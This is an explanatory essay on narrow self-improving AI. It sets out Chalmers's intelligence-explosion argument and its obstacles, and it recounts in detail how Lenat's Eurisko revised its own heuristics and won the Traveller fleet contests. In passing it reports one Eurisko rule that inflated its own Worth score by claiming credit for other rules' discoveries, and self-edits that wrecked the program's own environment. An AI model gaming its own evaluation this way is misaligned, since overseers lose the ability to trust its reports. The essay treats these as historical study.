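# Self-improvement in narrow AI systems: Eurisko, AutoML and self-play

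## What would it mean for self-improvement to stay narrow?

An AI system improves itself when its output makes it, or its successor, better at something. Programs have done this for more than forty years. In the early 1980s, Eurisko revised its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search towards promising options. From the 2010s, automated machine learning used software to help design learning systems, and self-play trained game programs by having them play copies of themselves. Language-model systems that rewrite their own code followed in 2025 and 2026.

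Much of the interest in these loops comes from an old argument that each gain in ability could lead to further gains and improve most other abilities too. A program that gets steadily better at one board game and at nothing else does not fit that prediction. The program may be too weak a case to count, or the argument may have a gap. To decide which, we need a version of the argument precise enough that we could identify where it fails.

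### From Good to Chalmers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines, since that is one of those activities. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

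In this form, Good's argument does not apply to narrow systems. He defines his machine as better than people at everything, so the argument does not address whether a machine skilled at design would also gain other skills.

The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for that question in *The Singularity* (2010). He first restated Good's reasoning in terms of growing intelligence and found that it depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He then rewrote the argument without the notion of intelligence, because some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, and abilities that occur together in humans need not occur together in machines.

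Chalmers states the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings an at least proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is a correlated capacity, something people care about that rises when G rises far enough. In Good's version, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers offers an alternative in which G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that people can create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems could create still better programmers.

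The formal version measures each capacity by a parameter, a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. For any such parameter G, Chalmers defines a second parameter, G′, as the highest value of G among the systems that a given system can create. If a program scores 10 on G and the best program it could write would score 11, its G′ is 11.

He then needs two relations between parameters. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). Double G, and H at least doubles. G *loosely tracks* H if for every level y of H there is a level x of G such that any system with G above x has H above y. Loose tracking allows a thousandfold rise in G to buy a sliver of H, so long as H never gets stuck for good. (The verb is a little misleading, since H is what has to keep up.)

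G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system if that system's G′ is greater than its G and G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from it. A system is downstream if it descends from the starting system through a chain of creations, each with a higher G than the last. Chalmers's two premises are that some G is self-amplifying relative to us, and that this G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.

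The explosion follows by induction. Call the starting system AI₀, and let AI₁ be the system with the highest G that AI₀ can create. Since AI₀'s G′ is greater than its G, G(AI₁) is greater than G(AI₀). Write δ for the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), a number above 1. AI₁ beats AI₀ on G by the factor δ, so strict tracking requires it to beat AI₀ on G′ by at least δ as well:

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) = δ × G(AI₁)

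The equality holds because AI₁ is the best that AI₀ can create. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ whose G is at least δ times its own, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to everything after it. After n generations:

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

With δ above 1, the right-hand side eventually exceeds any number. H loosely tracks G, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. The chain reaches that level of G, so it reaches that level of H too. Chalmers adds one condition, "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems.

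### Two growth curves

The argument depends mostly on strict tracking, as a small calculation shows. Suppose G starts at 100 and each generation builds a successor 10% better than itself. Now suppose instead that the first step is 10% but each later step is half the size of the one before, which is Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns.

| Generation | Every step 10% | Steps of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
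|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

A system whose steps stay constant passes a hundredfold rise at generation 49. One whose steps halve each generation never gets more than about 21% above its start, and it makes most of that gain in the first three generations. Yet both improve in every generation, so both could truthfully be called "self-improving".

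Shrinking steps do not always lead to a ceiling, though. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a process which adds 1/n in its nth round grows without limit, though so slowly that it needs 12,367 rounds to pass ten times its first addition. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how fast the steps shrink, which is rarely clear from a short record. Ord concludes more generally that returns over a finite stretch cannot show whether a process will explode without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. This makes it hard to judge programs that ran for only a handful of rounds. After two generations, the columns in the table are only 5.5 points apart, well within the noise of most measurements of machine ability.

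The induction also counts generations without specifying how long each one takes, so 49 of them could take a weekend or a century. Ord calls the length of one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and estimates it at seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent), months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to today's chip-printing technology. He argues that the quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at AI research, and would probably saturate soon if everything else stayed the same. Narrow self-improving programs tend to have quick loops, so on Ord's account we should expect them to level off early.

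Strict tracking also depends on the scale used to measure G. If G is replaced by its logarithm, the steady 10% steps become equal additions, which shrink as a percentage of the total, so strict tracking fails even though the process has not changed. Chalmers concedes this and restricts his argument to measures that accord with an intuitive sense of intelligence. Ord's example is chess, where the progress of programs looks roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. Taking the logarithm does not change whether a quantity grows without bound, but it can change whether the quantity grows "proportionately", so a claim that some program showed or failed to show proportionate gains means little unless it specifies the scale.

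### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers groups objections to his conclusion by the step of the argument they attack. A *structural obstacle* is a reason why a capacity fails to amplify itself. There may be no better systems left to find. The starting system may be below the takeoff point, so its G′ does not exceed its G and even the first step fails. Or returns may diminish, as in the right-hand column of the table.

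Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but doubts that it is decisive. A 10% gain in the relevant abilities might lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by far more than 10%. He notes that the fairly small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This comparison is weak support, because it suggests that a small advantage can matter a great deal once, while the induction needs it to matter at every step. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack adequate support and that Chalmers's defence of them does not overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers responds to 26 commentaries on his article in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

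*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a more specific account of when returns diminish for coding agents that edit their own code. If the set of changes an agent can reach, its search space, stays fixed and quality has an upper bound, repeated self-modification runs into strictly diminishing returns. If the modifications enlarge the set, progress may come in jumps instead. An observer can check old programs as well as new ones for whether later rounds had access to changes that were out of reach in the first.

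Under a *correlation obstacle*, G can explode without H rising with it. Programming ability might climb without limit while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stays where it was. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations a substantive open question, though he suspects there will be enough of them to make any explosion interesting. Ord describes how the link could break in current systems, where much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method trains systems on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may plateau wherever no such check exists. A measure of skill in one domain could even go to infinity while a broader measure stayed finite, which would mean only that the problems of that domain were, in effect, solved.

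Chalmers's fallback reply is that G need only track H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H, rather than H itself. A programmer who plays chess badly can still write a strong chess program. Similarly, a machine that could only write software might produce systems with every ability it lacked. To judge whether a self-improving program's gains were narrow, we therefore have to consider what it could build as well as how it performs on unfamiliar tasks.

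*Manifestation obstacles* are the same thing as defeaters. The capacity exists, but something prevents its use: war, a shortage of resources, a decision by people to stop, or a disinclination in the machines themselves. Chalmers thinks these are the most serious obstacles to an actual intelligence explosion. A small research program faces more mundane equivalents, such as running out of computer time or the developer moving to another project. Researchers still need to rule these out before treating a plateau as evidence about the self-improvement loop itself.

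### Why weak programs count as tests

None of the programs from Eurisko to AlphaZero came close to human intelligence in general, but Chalmers notes in an aside that the argument does not, in principle, require starting at the human level. A system far below it would do if it could improve itself or design better systems, and its successors could do the same. He adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent has it. His examples in 2010 were Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", a theoretical design that no one had implemented, and biological evolution, which he considered too indirect to count as creation in his sense.

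The definitions allow for the aside, because G is self-amplifying *relative to* a starting system, which could be a program that fits on one computer. A weak program that amplified itself generation after generation would be strong support for the first premise, whereas one that failed would show only that its kind of system, at its level, does not amplify itself. Chalmers needs only one type of system for which the tracking relations hold, and he can always answer that it has not appeared yet, so a single failure would do little to weaken his argument. A long run of failures with a common cause would weaken it more, particularly if the cause seemed likely to operate in stronger systems too.

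"Narrow" can also mean two things. In the strong sense, self-improvement stays narrow when G amplifies itself and H doesn't rise, which is a correlation obstacle. In the weak sense, it stays narrow because G stopped rising before it could have lifted much else. From outside, both look like a program that got better at one thing, but their implications differ because loose tracking implies a rise in H only once G is large enough. A system whose G rose by 21% and stopped therefore doesn't test the second premise. The harder part of observing narrowness in the strong sense would be finding a capacity that had amplified itself a long way.

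### Three arrangements of a loop

Whether G′ could have risen depends on how the loop is built. The crucial part is the improver, the rule set, search procedure or learning algorithm that produces the next, better version of a system. The division into three arrangements below is this reference's own, though several surveys from 2026 divide the field similarly.

The simplest arrangement has a *fixed improver that raises performance*. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, is an example. Its neural network improves, and the games it plays become training data for the next round, but the learning algorithm that turns those games into a better network doesn't change. The loop is closed because outputs return to the improver as inputs, though they never become part of it. A stronger player does supply better games to learn from, so improvement leads to further improvement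 to some degree, but only the results can show whether the gains are proportional to the player's strength.

In another arrangement, the *improver designs other systems*. Architecture search, a branch of automated machine learning, uses a search procedure to design neural networks for tasks such as recognising images. An image-recognition network does not design networks, so however well it does its own job, the improvement stops after one step unless someone feeds the result back into the search.

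Another case is the *improver that works on itself*. Some of Eurisko's heuristics operated on heuristics, so one change could alter the heuristics that would make the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky had this kind of system in mind when he framed the idea of recursive self-improvement in the 2000s. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he defined the term as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, beyond its performance on tasks. The recursion can continue through a separate successor instead of edits to the system's own files, as long as the successor takes over the job of improving.

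Real systems don't fit neatly into the three arrangements, usually because some layer stays fixed while the rest changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is made. In evaluator-guided search, a program proposes candidates and an automatic test selects among them. By the survey's standard, this is a precursor of recursive self-improvement, because the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating stay largely the same. The survey notes that even agents that modify themselves may use a fixed procedure to generate and judge the modifications. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates changes that vanish at the end of an episode, changes that persist, and changes to the procedures behind future updates. It warns against reading these differences as levels of intelligence.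 The same caution applies to the three arrangements, since a fixed improver can produce a far stronger system than a self-revising one does.

How much a fixed layer matters is disputed. Ord thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some gains but is very unlikely to take off while the model inside it stays the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence of saturation, since new tools and code can widen what the agent can reach. The two positions are compatible because Ord is estimating how far such a loop will go, not claiming that a frozen model proves it will stop.

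An experiment can show whether a system benefits from revising its own improver, even when a diagram of the system cannot. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a "fixed-improver control", in which the process is run twice, once with the improver free to change and once with the original improver kept in place while everything else improves. If the first run does better, revising the improver contributed to the result; if the two runs match, it did not, however impressive the final system is. The control does not identify which piece of acquired knowledge produced a useful revision. But without some comparison of this kind, a rising score could come either from a better improver or from a good one that kept running unchanged.

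### Five questions for each case

For any of these systems, we first need to establish what improved and on which scale: skill at a task, the quality of designs, or the ability to make further improvements. Only the last is a candidate for G. We then need to establish whether the system's outputs fed back into the improver and, if so, whether they served as data or became working parts of it.

One question is where the system's improvement levelled off and what stopped it. A fixed search space, a perfect score and an exhausted budget all produce a plateau, but only some of them are structural obstacles in Chalmers's sense. Another question is what else improved, including performance on tasks that the system was not trained or optimised for (transfer) and the offshoots that it could build.

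The last question is how much people contributed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that recursive improvement can run through a mix of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, so we have to specify how much humans are involved and where. A person who discards bad results, picks the next problem or rewrites the scoring rule is part of the improver. If the gains stop when that person stops contributing, G′ belonged to the person and the program together, not the program alone.

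## How did Eurisko revise its own rules, and what did it find?

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that could not change its own rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote AM for his doctorate to see whether a large set of heuristics could guide the invention of mathematical concepts. According to Lenat's *AM* (1976), the program started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept had about 25 named slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them empty at first. AM repeatedly picked a slot and tried to fill it. In doing so, it often defined new concepts, which added more empty slots.

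AM reached the idea of number by loosening its test for whether two sets are equal. It had compared random pairs of sets and found hardly any that were equal, and one of its heuristics was to loosen any test that rarely succeeds. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the original test as a procedure that takes an element from the first set, checks that the second set contains it, removes it from both, and repeats. AM dropped the check and removed one element from each set at every step. The altered procedure succeeds when both sets run out together, so it tests whether they are the same size.

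From there AM went on to arithmetic, prime numbers and the conjecture that every number has a unique set of prime factors. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) reports that AM's longest run took one hour of processor time and produced about 200 new concepts, roughly half of them reasonable by human standards. Entirely on its own, AM found no mathematics that people didn't already know.

AM could not inspect or change its own heuristics, which were blocks of code, and the rules written for sets worked poorly once it moved on to numbers. Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976 to remove that limit by having the program study heuristics as well as other subjects.

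### Units, worth and agendas

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) is the main account of the program's design. Everything the program worked with was a *unit*, a named record of slots and their values. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for example, had one slot for the kinds of weapon it belonged to and another that named a separate unit, which held the gun's chance of hitting at short range. Most values were the names of other units, so the units formed a network. A new fact about weapons in general had to be entered only once to apply to every weapon.

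Units also carried scores from 0 to 1,000. The Worth slot recorded the usefulness of the thing the unit described. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as simulated ships armed with them kept losing to ships with thick armour. A separate slot recorded how useful the unit had been to the program. That score fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and gained little from it.

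Eurisko organised its work in three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it and reviewed the result. The outer loop selected a topic, such as number theory or games, and worked on it for minutes to, in rare cases, days of processor time. Each topic had its own agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. The middle loop took the top task and re-rated it, because those reasons might no longer hold. If the task now scored below the second one, Eurisko put it back on the agenda and took the new top task. The inner loop selected heuristics that might help with the task and ran them within limits on time and memory.

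In the review, Eurisko recorded how many heuristics had succeeded and what resources they had used. It usually put a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed later. If one of the new tasks succeeded, the original task rose in priority.

Eurisko stored heuristics as units too. Lenat prints one for generalising tests that rarely succeed. It had slots for when the rule applied, what resources it needed (at least ten seconds of processor time), which tasks it should add to the agenda and how it should change the Worth of other units. It also had its own Worth, 600, and a record of its good and bad results. Mathematical operations had most of the same slots, so a rule for lowering the Worth of unproductive operations could also be applied, unmodified, to unproductive rules. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules.

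This uniformity was not enough at first. In the early versions, each heuristic had one large condition and one large action, both written in the programming language Lisp, and changing part of either almost always broke the rule. Lenat made self-revision workable by redesigning the language in which Eurisko wrote its rules. Over six years he divided conditions and actions into many specialised slots, and the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce sensible rules. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

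### A rule that changed another rule

Lenat illustrates the process with a heuristic called H12, which had been in use for a long time. Another heuristic was to try generalising any operation with a long record of success. Since H12 was itself an operation, Eurisko put the task of generalising it on an agenda.

When the task came up, a third heuristic examined the slot that held H12's preliminary test, a quick check of whether the rule might be relevant. The conditions in that slot were joined by AND, so all of them had to hold. The heuristic replaced AND with OR, so that any one of them would do. The variant passed its preliminary test much more often but passed the full test of relevance no more often than before, so the change only made Eurisko consider the rule in more situations where it was of no use. The preliminary check was not noticeably quicker either.

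Eurisko deleted the variant and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition, another prohibited generalising that slot, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and tracked the results. The first prohibition and a variant of the second became permanent.

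The earlier paper contains a similar story with different details. In it, Lenat uses the label H12 for another rule, and Eurisko altered H13, which recommended creating specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. The alteration removed the second of H13's two conditions. This did much more damage, because the new rule fired continually and flooded the program with worthless tasks. Another heuristic detected the flood, and Eurisko eventually wrote H17, a rule against replacing AND in the conditions of heuristics. Lenat adds that Eurisko built H17 from existing templates. The two accounts may describe separate episodes or the same one.

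Either way, a failure changed how the program would make its next rules, which AM could not do. But each lesson removed a bad option from the search space without adding a new one.

### What the new rules were worth

The 1982 paper also contains a rare before-and-after measurement. The heuristic H13 applied to heuristics and was itself useful only occasionally, so at one point Eurisko applied H13 to itself. Lenat sorted the results, then restarted the program from the beginning with the four new heuristics that had the highest Worth, including H17.

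| Variants of H13 produced | First run | Run with four added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Identical to the original in effect | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| So specialised they would never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The whole run took 75 tasks instead of about 500, and 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. Since the starting program was otherwise the same, the improvement came from the added rules. The comparison resembles the fixed-improver control described earlier.

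The revised program wasted far less effort but found two potentially useful variants, the same number as before. It also still produced four harmful variants, which Lenat could eliminate only by writing new rules by hand. The second run used the same problem from which the program had learned the four rules, so it does not show how much they would have helped on other problems. The paper gives no figures for a third round, so we can't tell whether the gain in efficiency continued or grew.

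### The fleet contests of 1981 and 1982

Eurisko's best-known results came from a science-fiction war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules about costs and trade-offs. The designs largely decided the battles. According to Lenat, a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, and a ship had about 50 parameters with some 10 values each. That gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship before the rules exclude any, which is too many to try one by one.

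Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 units by hand to represent the weapons, types of damage and rules of combat, and he added three heuristics for managing simulated battles, for example by recognising a stalemate. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet was about twenty such ships, and most human competitors reached a similar conclusion.

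Eurisko altered the fleet at random, discarded illegal designs and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that satisfied one rule and violated the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules then constrained the next round of alterations.

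The fleets gradually gained more but smaller ships with thicker armour, and large numbers of small missiles replaced the big guns. Eurisko generalised this into a "nearly extreme" rule, which was to go close to the limit, but not all the way, in almost every design decision. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships permitted. Their agility was just above the minimum, and they carried one of each type of small weapon instead of none or many.

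Some of the oddest designs began as accidents. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy failed to hit it round after round. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of the fleet. A general rule then led it to look for something that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest available guidance computer and a single weapon that most players ignored, though this ship was nearly useless against anything else.

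The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. In a typical battle, its 96 ships faced 20. After the first exchange of fire, 81 ships remained against 15, after the second 70 against 11, and after two more 46 against 1. Several opponents resigned early. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship at the front, repair all the others behind it and restart the battle as often as he liked. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

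Lenat estimated that the 1981 fleet took roughly 500 hours of processor time, a considerable amount for the time. The often-quoted figure of 1,300 hours comes from the later paper and is the cumulative total after both contests. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 simulated battles, which would average three minutes each over 500 hours. That fits Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes per battle if most were short.

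### What survived the change of rules

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to block the strangest features of the winning fleet. For instance, they prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. Eurisko's specific design rules had depended on the 1981 rulebook, so many were now useless or illegal, but Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game still held. Eurisko used its "nearly extreme" rule to quickly design a ship with great offensive power and practically no defence, which proved decisive in the final. It won again with a fleet of mostly very fast, unarmoured ships, whereas most of its 1981 fleet had been slow and heavily armoured.

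Lenat told Johnson that the tournament's final rules appeared only a week or so beforehand, and that a week would not have been enough in the first year. Eurisko evidently saved time by using what it had kept from 1981, which is the best evidence that it learned something it could reuse.

The amount of time is harder to determine. Nobody reports starting Eurisko afresh on the 1982 rules for comparison, and Lenat brought a year of his own experience to the second attempt. The second contest also may not have been harder than the first. Lenat thought the new rules had opened more loopholes than they closed. One of them rewarded a damaged ship for firing on itself and sinking, so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

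Eurisko did not compete a third time. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

Lenat said that Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes and accidental interactions in the game's rules, and he thought few of them applied to real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, enough to run the ship. Lenat did not consider this a failure, because the aim was to win. He thought the program's lack of common sense about ships helped, because human players were relying on analogies with real ones.

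### How much of the work was Lenat's

Lenat let Eurisko run overnight and went through the results each morning. He removed heuristics he considered wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

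The 60/40 split is only an impression, and it concerns the contest rather than Eurisko's capacity for self-improvement. The morning review matters more for judging that capacity than the percentages suggest, because Lenat became part of the improver by discarding bad rules every 12 hours. He describes no fleet-design run of comparable length without such a review. The program's own scores could not reliably replace his review, since one rule reached nearly the maximum Worth by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

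Even in the contest, it is sometimes unclear whether Lenat or Eurisko found a design. One effective design was a fighter that could travel to battle on its own, so the fleet needed no carrier ships. Lenat writes that Eurisko came across this more or less by accident and did not properly appreciate its significance. He also writes that one of the heuristics "caused us to consider" having warships also serve as fuel tankers.

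### Results in the other domains

Lenat counts eight task domains: fleet design, mathematics, Lisp programming, simulated evolution, games in general, chip design, the study of heuristics and the invention of new slots. The results varied widely.

The fullest counts of Eurisko's results come from mathematics, where it started with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics. Lenat and two colleagues, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, had condensed the heuristics from AM's set. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered another 1,000 concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Those 200 included eleven valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using the inverse even once. Eurisko derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is quick but whose inverse, finding all the factorisations of a number,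 is slow.

Eurisko found none of the powerful new heuristics that Lenat had hoped for in set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored the area thoroughly, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly. AM, which could not revise its heuristics, had produced about 100 reasonable concepts in an hour. Comparing the two programs is only a rough test, since the machines and the standards of judgement may have differed, but it gives no evidence that self-revision made mathematical discovery faster.

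Eurisko did better at chip design, where the task was to arrange metal and semiconductor materials in three-dimensional circuits, which few people had yet explored. It first worked with the movement of individual charge carriers and rediscovered standard components such as the silicon diode. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineering professor, decided that this level was too low, and the team switched to the paths along which current flows. Heuristics about symmetry then led almost at once to a compact device that computed two logical functions simultaneously and became the building block for later designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. Lenat describes one impractical find, a very small memory cell that was most efficient on the surface of a Möbius strip.

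In the evolution experiments, simulated animals competed and the fittest produced altered offspring. Eurisko recorded which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and made those combinations more likely. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. Lenat reports that evolution made almost no progress with random changes and rapid progress with guided ones, though he gives no numbers.

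Go was a test of whether general strategies would carry over to another game. Someone who did not know the rules of Go had written a few broad strategies, such as the feint and the trap, with chess and bridge in mind. Eurisko found specialised versions of them for Go. It never played very well, and Lenat presents the result only as a demonstration that the strategies applied to the game.

Eurisko's work on Lisp also exposed a fault in the version it used. Eurisko tried to speed up a standard equality test by running a simpler test first. This should not have helped, but it did, and the maintainers then fixed the fault. Eurisko was less successful at improving its own code.

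### In what sense Eurisko was narrow

Eurisko was less narrow than a chess program. It designed fleets, chips and imaginary animals, and the same starting heuristics worked in different subjects. Lenat traces one of them, which was to see what happens when two parts of something coincide. In arithmetic, adding a number to itself gives doubling, and multiplying it by itself gives squaring. In the fleet game, making a fighter its own carrier gave the self-launching design. In chip design, one piece of metal could control both the gate above it and the gate below.

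But this breadth came mainly from the program's builders. They wrote the general heuristics, and for each new subject they entered the concepts by hand and provided a way to test ideas inside the machine. The test also limited what the program could find. Lenat pointed out that a discovery program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws but never at Einstein's.

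Eurisko's method was general, but there is little evidence that what it learned in one domain helped it in others. The fleet rules it learned were specific to one edition of *Traveller*, and even the most general of them, the "nearly extreme" rule, was about that game. The rules against tampering with AND could apply to heuristics in any subject, as could some of the new slots. However, in *EURISKO*, Lenat reports no test of whether learning in one domain improved results in another.

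### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about Eurisko comes from Lenat. His accounts agree on the main points but sometimes differ on details. For example, the 1982 paper gives the fleet as 93 ships out of a possible 95, and the 1983 paper as 96 out of 100. Johnson relied on Lenat's papers and an interview with him, so his article does not independently confirm the contest results. Lenat refers readers to a 1981 report in a *Traveller* periodical for the full design of the winning fleet.

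For decades nobody but Lenat could examine Eurisko's code. He had kept it largely to himself, and later said that he no longer had a copy. In late 2023, hobbyists found it on SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where a password had protected his directory until his death. A programmer who uses the name White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. It includes AM, Eurisko and files related to *Traveller*, though the Eurisko and *Traveller* material is less clearly separated than the AM files. The code is dense and has few comments.

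White_Flame thought that the code might be complete, and reports that another user has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes" on a modern revival of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it. Researchers can therefore check the design described in the papers against working code, but this does not confirm the results. White_Flame does not report that anyone has evolved a winning fleet again or repeated the mathematics runs, and does not list what may be missing from the code. Anyone who tried to reproduce the fleets would also have to do the review that Lenat did each morning, because he helped choose which rules to keep.

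## Why did Eurisko stop improving?

Nobody measured a point at which Eurisko stopped improving. In his main account of the program, Lenat reported growing success at producing new heuristics, planned to concentrate on chip design and looked forward to a third fleet contest. By 1984 he had moved to another project, and no further gains were reported.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why Eurisko stopped improving. Lenat and his co-author John Seely Brown pointed to the language used to represent the programs' concepts. Ken Haase, who set out to rebuild Eurisko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed to discoveries that a program could not build on. Lenat started his next project from the view that Eurisko had too little knowledge. These explanations could all be true, but they imply different ways to have kept Eurisko improving.

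### Short definitions and long ones

AM's concepts were small programs. Each had a definition, written in Lisp, that tested whether an object was an example of the concept. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that the object was a set and that every element of it was a set. AM could generalise this by replacing "set" with "list", which produced a test for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. AM then treated the new concept as worth having and might later look for examples of it.

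Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp tests, not mathematics. Many of those tests happen to correspond to mathematical ideas because Lisp has mathematical roots. He wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown drew a general lesson about the "crucial and unique role of representation" in forming theories.

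The length of the definitions matters because the number of possible expressions rises quickly with length. Ignoring grammar, a language with 20 symbols has 8,000 strings of three symbols and about ten trillion strings of ten. A program that makes changes more or less blindly will often find a useful concept if such concepts are among the short strings, but almost never if they are among the long ones.

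AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, but the operations that altered them stayed the same. Replacing one word in a two-line test changes the meaning of the whole test, and the result usually still makes sense. In half a page of code, the same replacement is more likely to clash with another part or alter an uninteresting detail. As AM built on its successes and its definitions grew, a smaller share of its results was therefore useful.

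Lenat lists four possible remedies: new operations for altering concepts, new heuristics to guide those operations, a new language in which the definitions would be short again, and closer work with a human expert. He began Eurisko to try to develop new heuristics, and he did not consider changing the language until 1979.

Heuristics were a worse starting point than mathematics. Many had a condition or an action more than a page long, and when Lenat let them modify one another, the results were terrible "time after time". Splitting the rules into small slots helped. Lenat found the new slots by looking for code that many rules shared. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot for final messages and removed the printing commands from the general action slot. He repeated this until no general condition or action slot remained.

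Eurisko could make such changes too. While it worked on chips, the slot listing a device's parts came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic proposed splitting any slot that had become unusually full, and another suggested ways to split it. Eurisko replaced the list with separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part. Lenat thought that, in the long run, this was among the most important things the program could do, but it rarely did it.

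### Eurisko's edits to its own code

Lenat gives no figures for how the share of useful new heuristics changed as the code got shorter. Other things also changed over the same six years, including the starting heuristics and the subjects he chose. Eurisko's work on Lisp programs is a better test. It modified some functions that Lenat had written up as units and others that remained ordinary blocks of code, and it succeeded only with the units. Because the same program made the changes in both cases, this comparison supports the representation explanation more strongly than the history does.

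About half of Eurisko's own functions had units, so the program could examine and change parts of itself. In one experiment, it found that the Lisp test EQ was a special case of another test, EQUAL. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ, which is faster but stricter, checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko then replaced each with the other in its own code. Lenat had chosen between them with some care when he wrote the code, so most changes from EQUAL to EQ caused errors, and most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless. A few changes were improvements.

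Other experiments were more destructive. Eurisko arrived at the concept of a Lisp atom, the language's basic indivisible object, by studying cases where EQ and EQUAL disagreed. It then began overwriting data attached to atoms, which wrecked the environment it ran in. Lenat found this hard to prevent. He compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where a random disturbance will probably cause an error rather than produce anything new.

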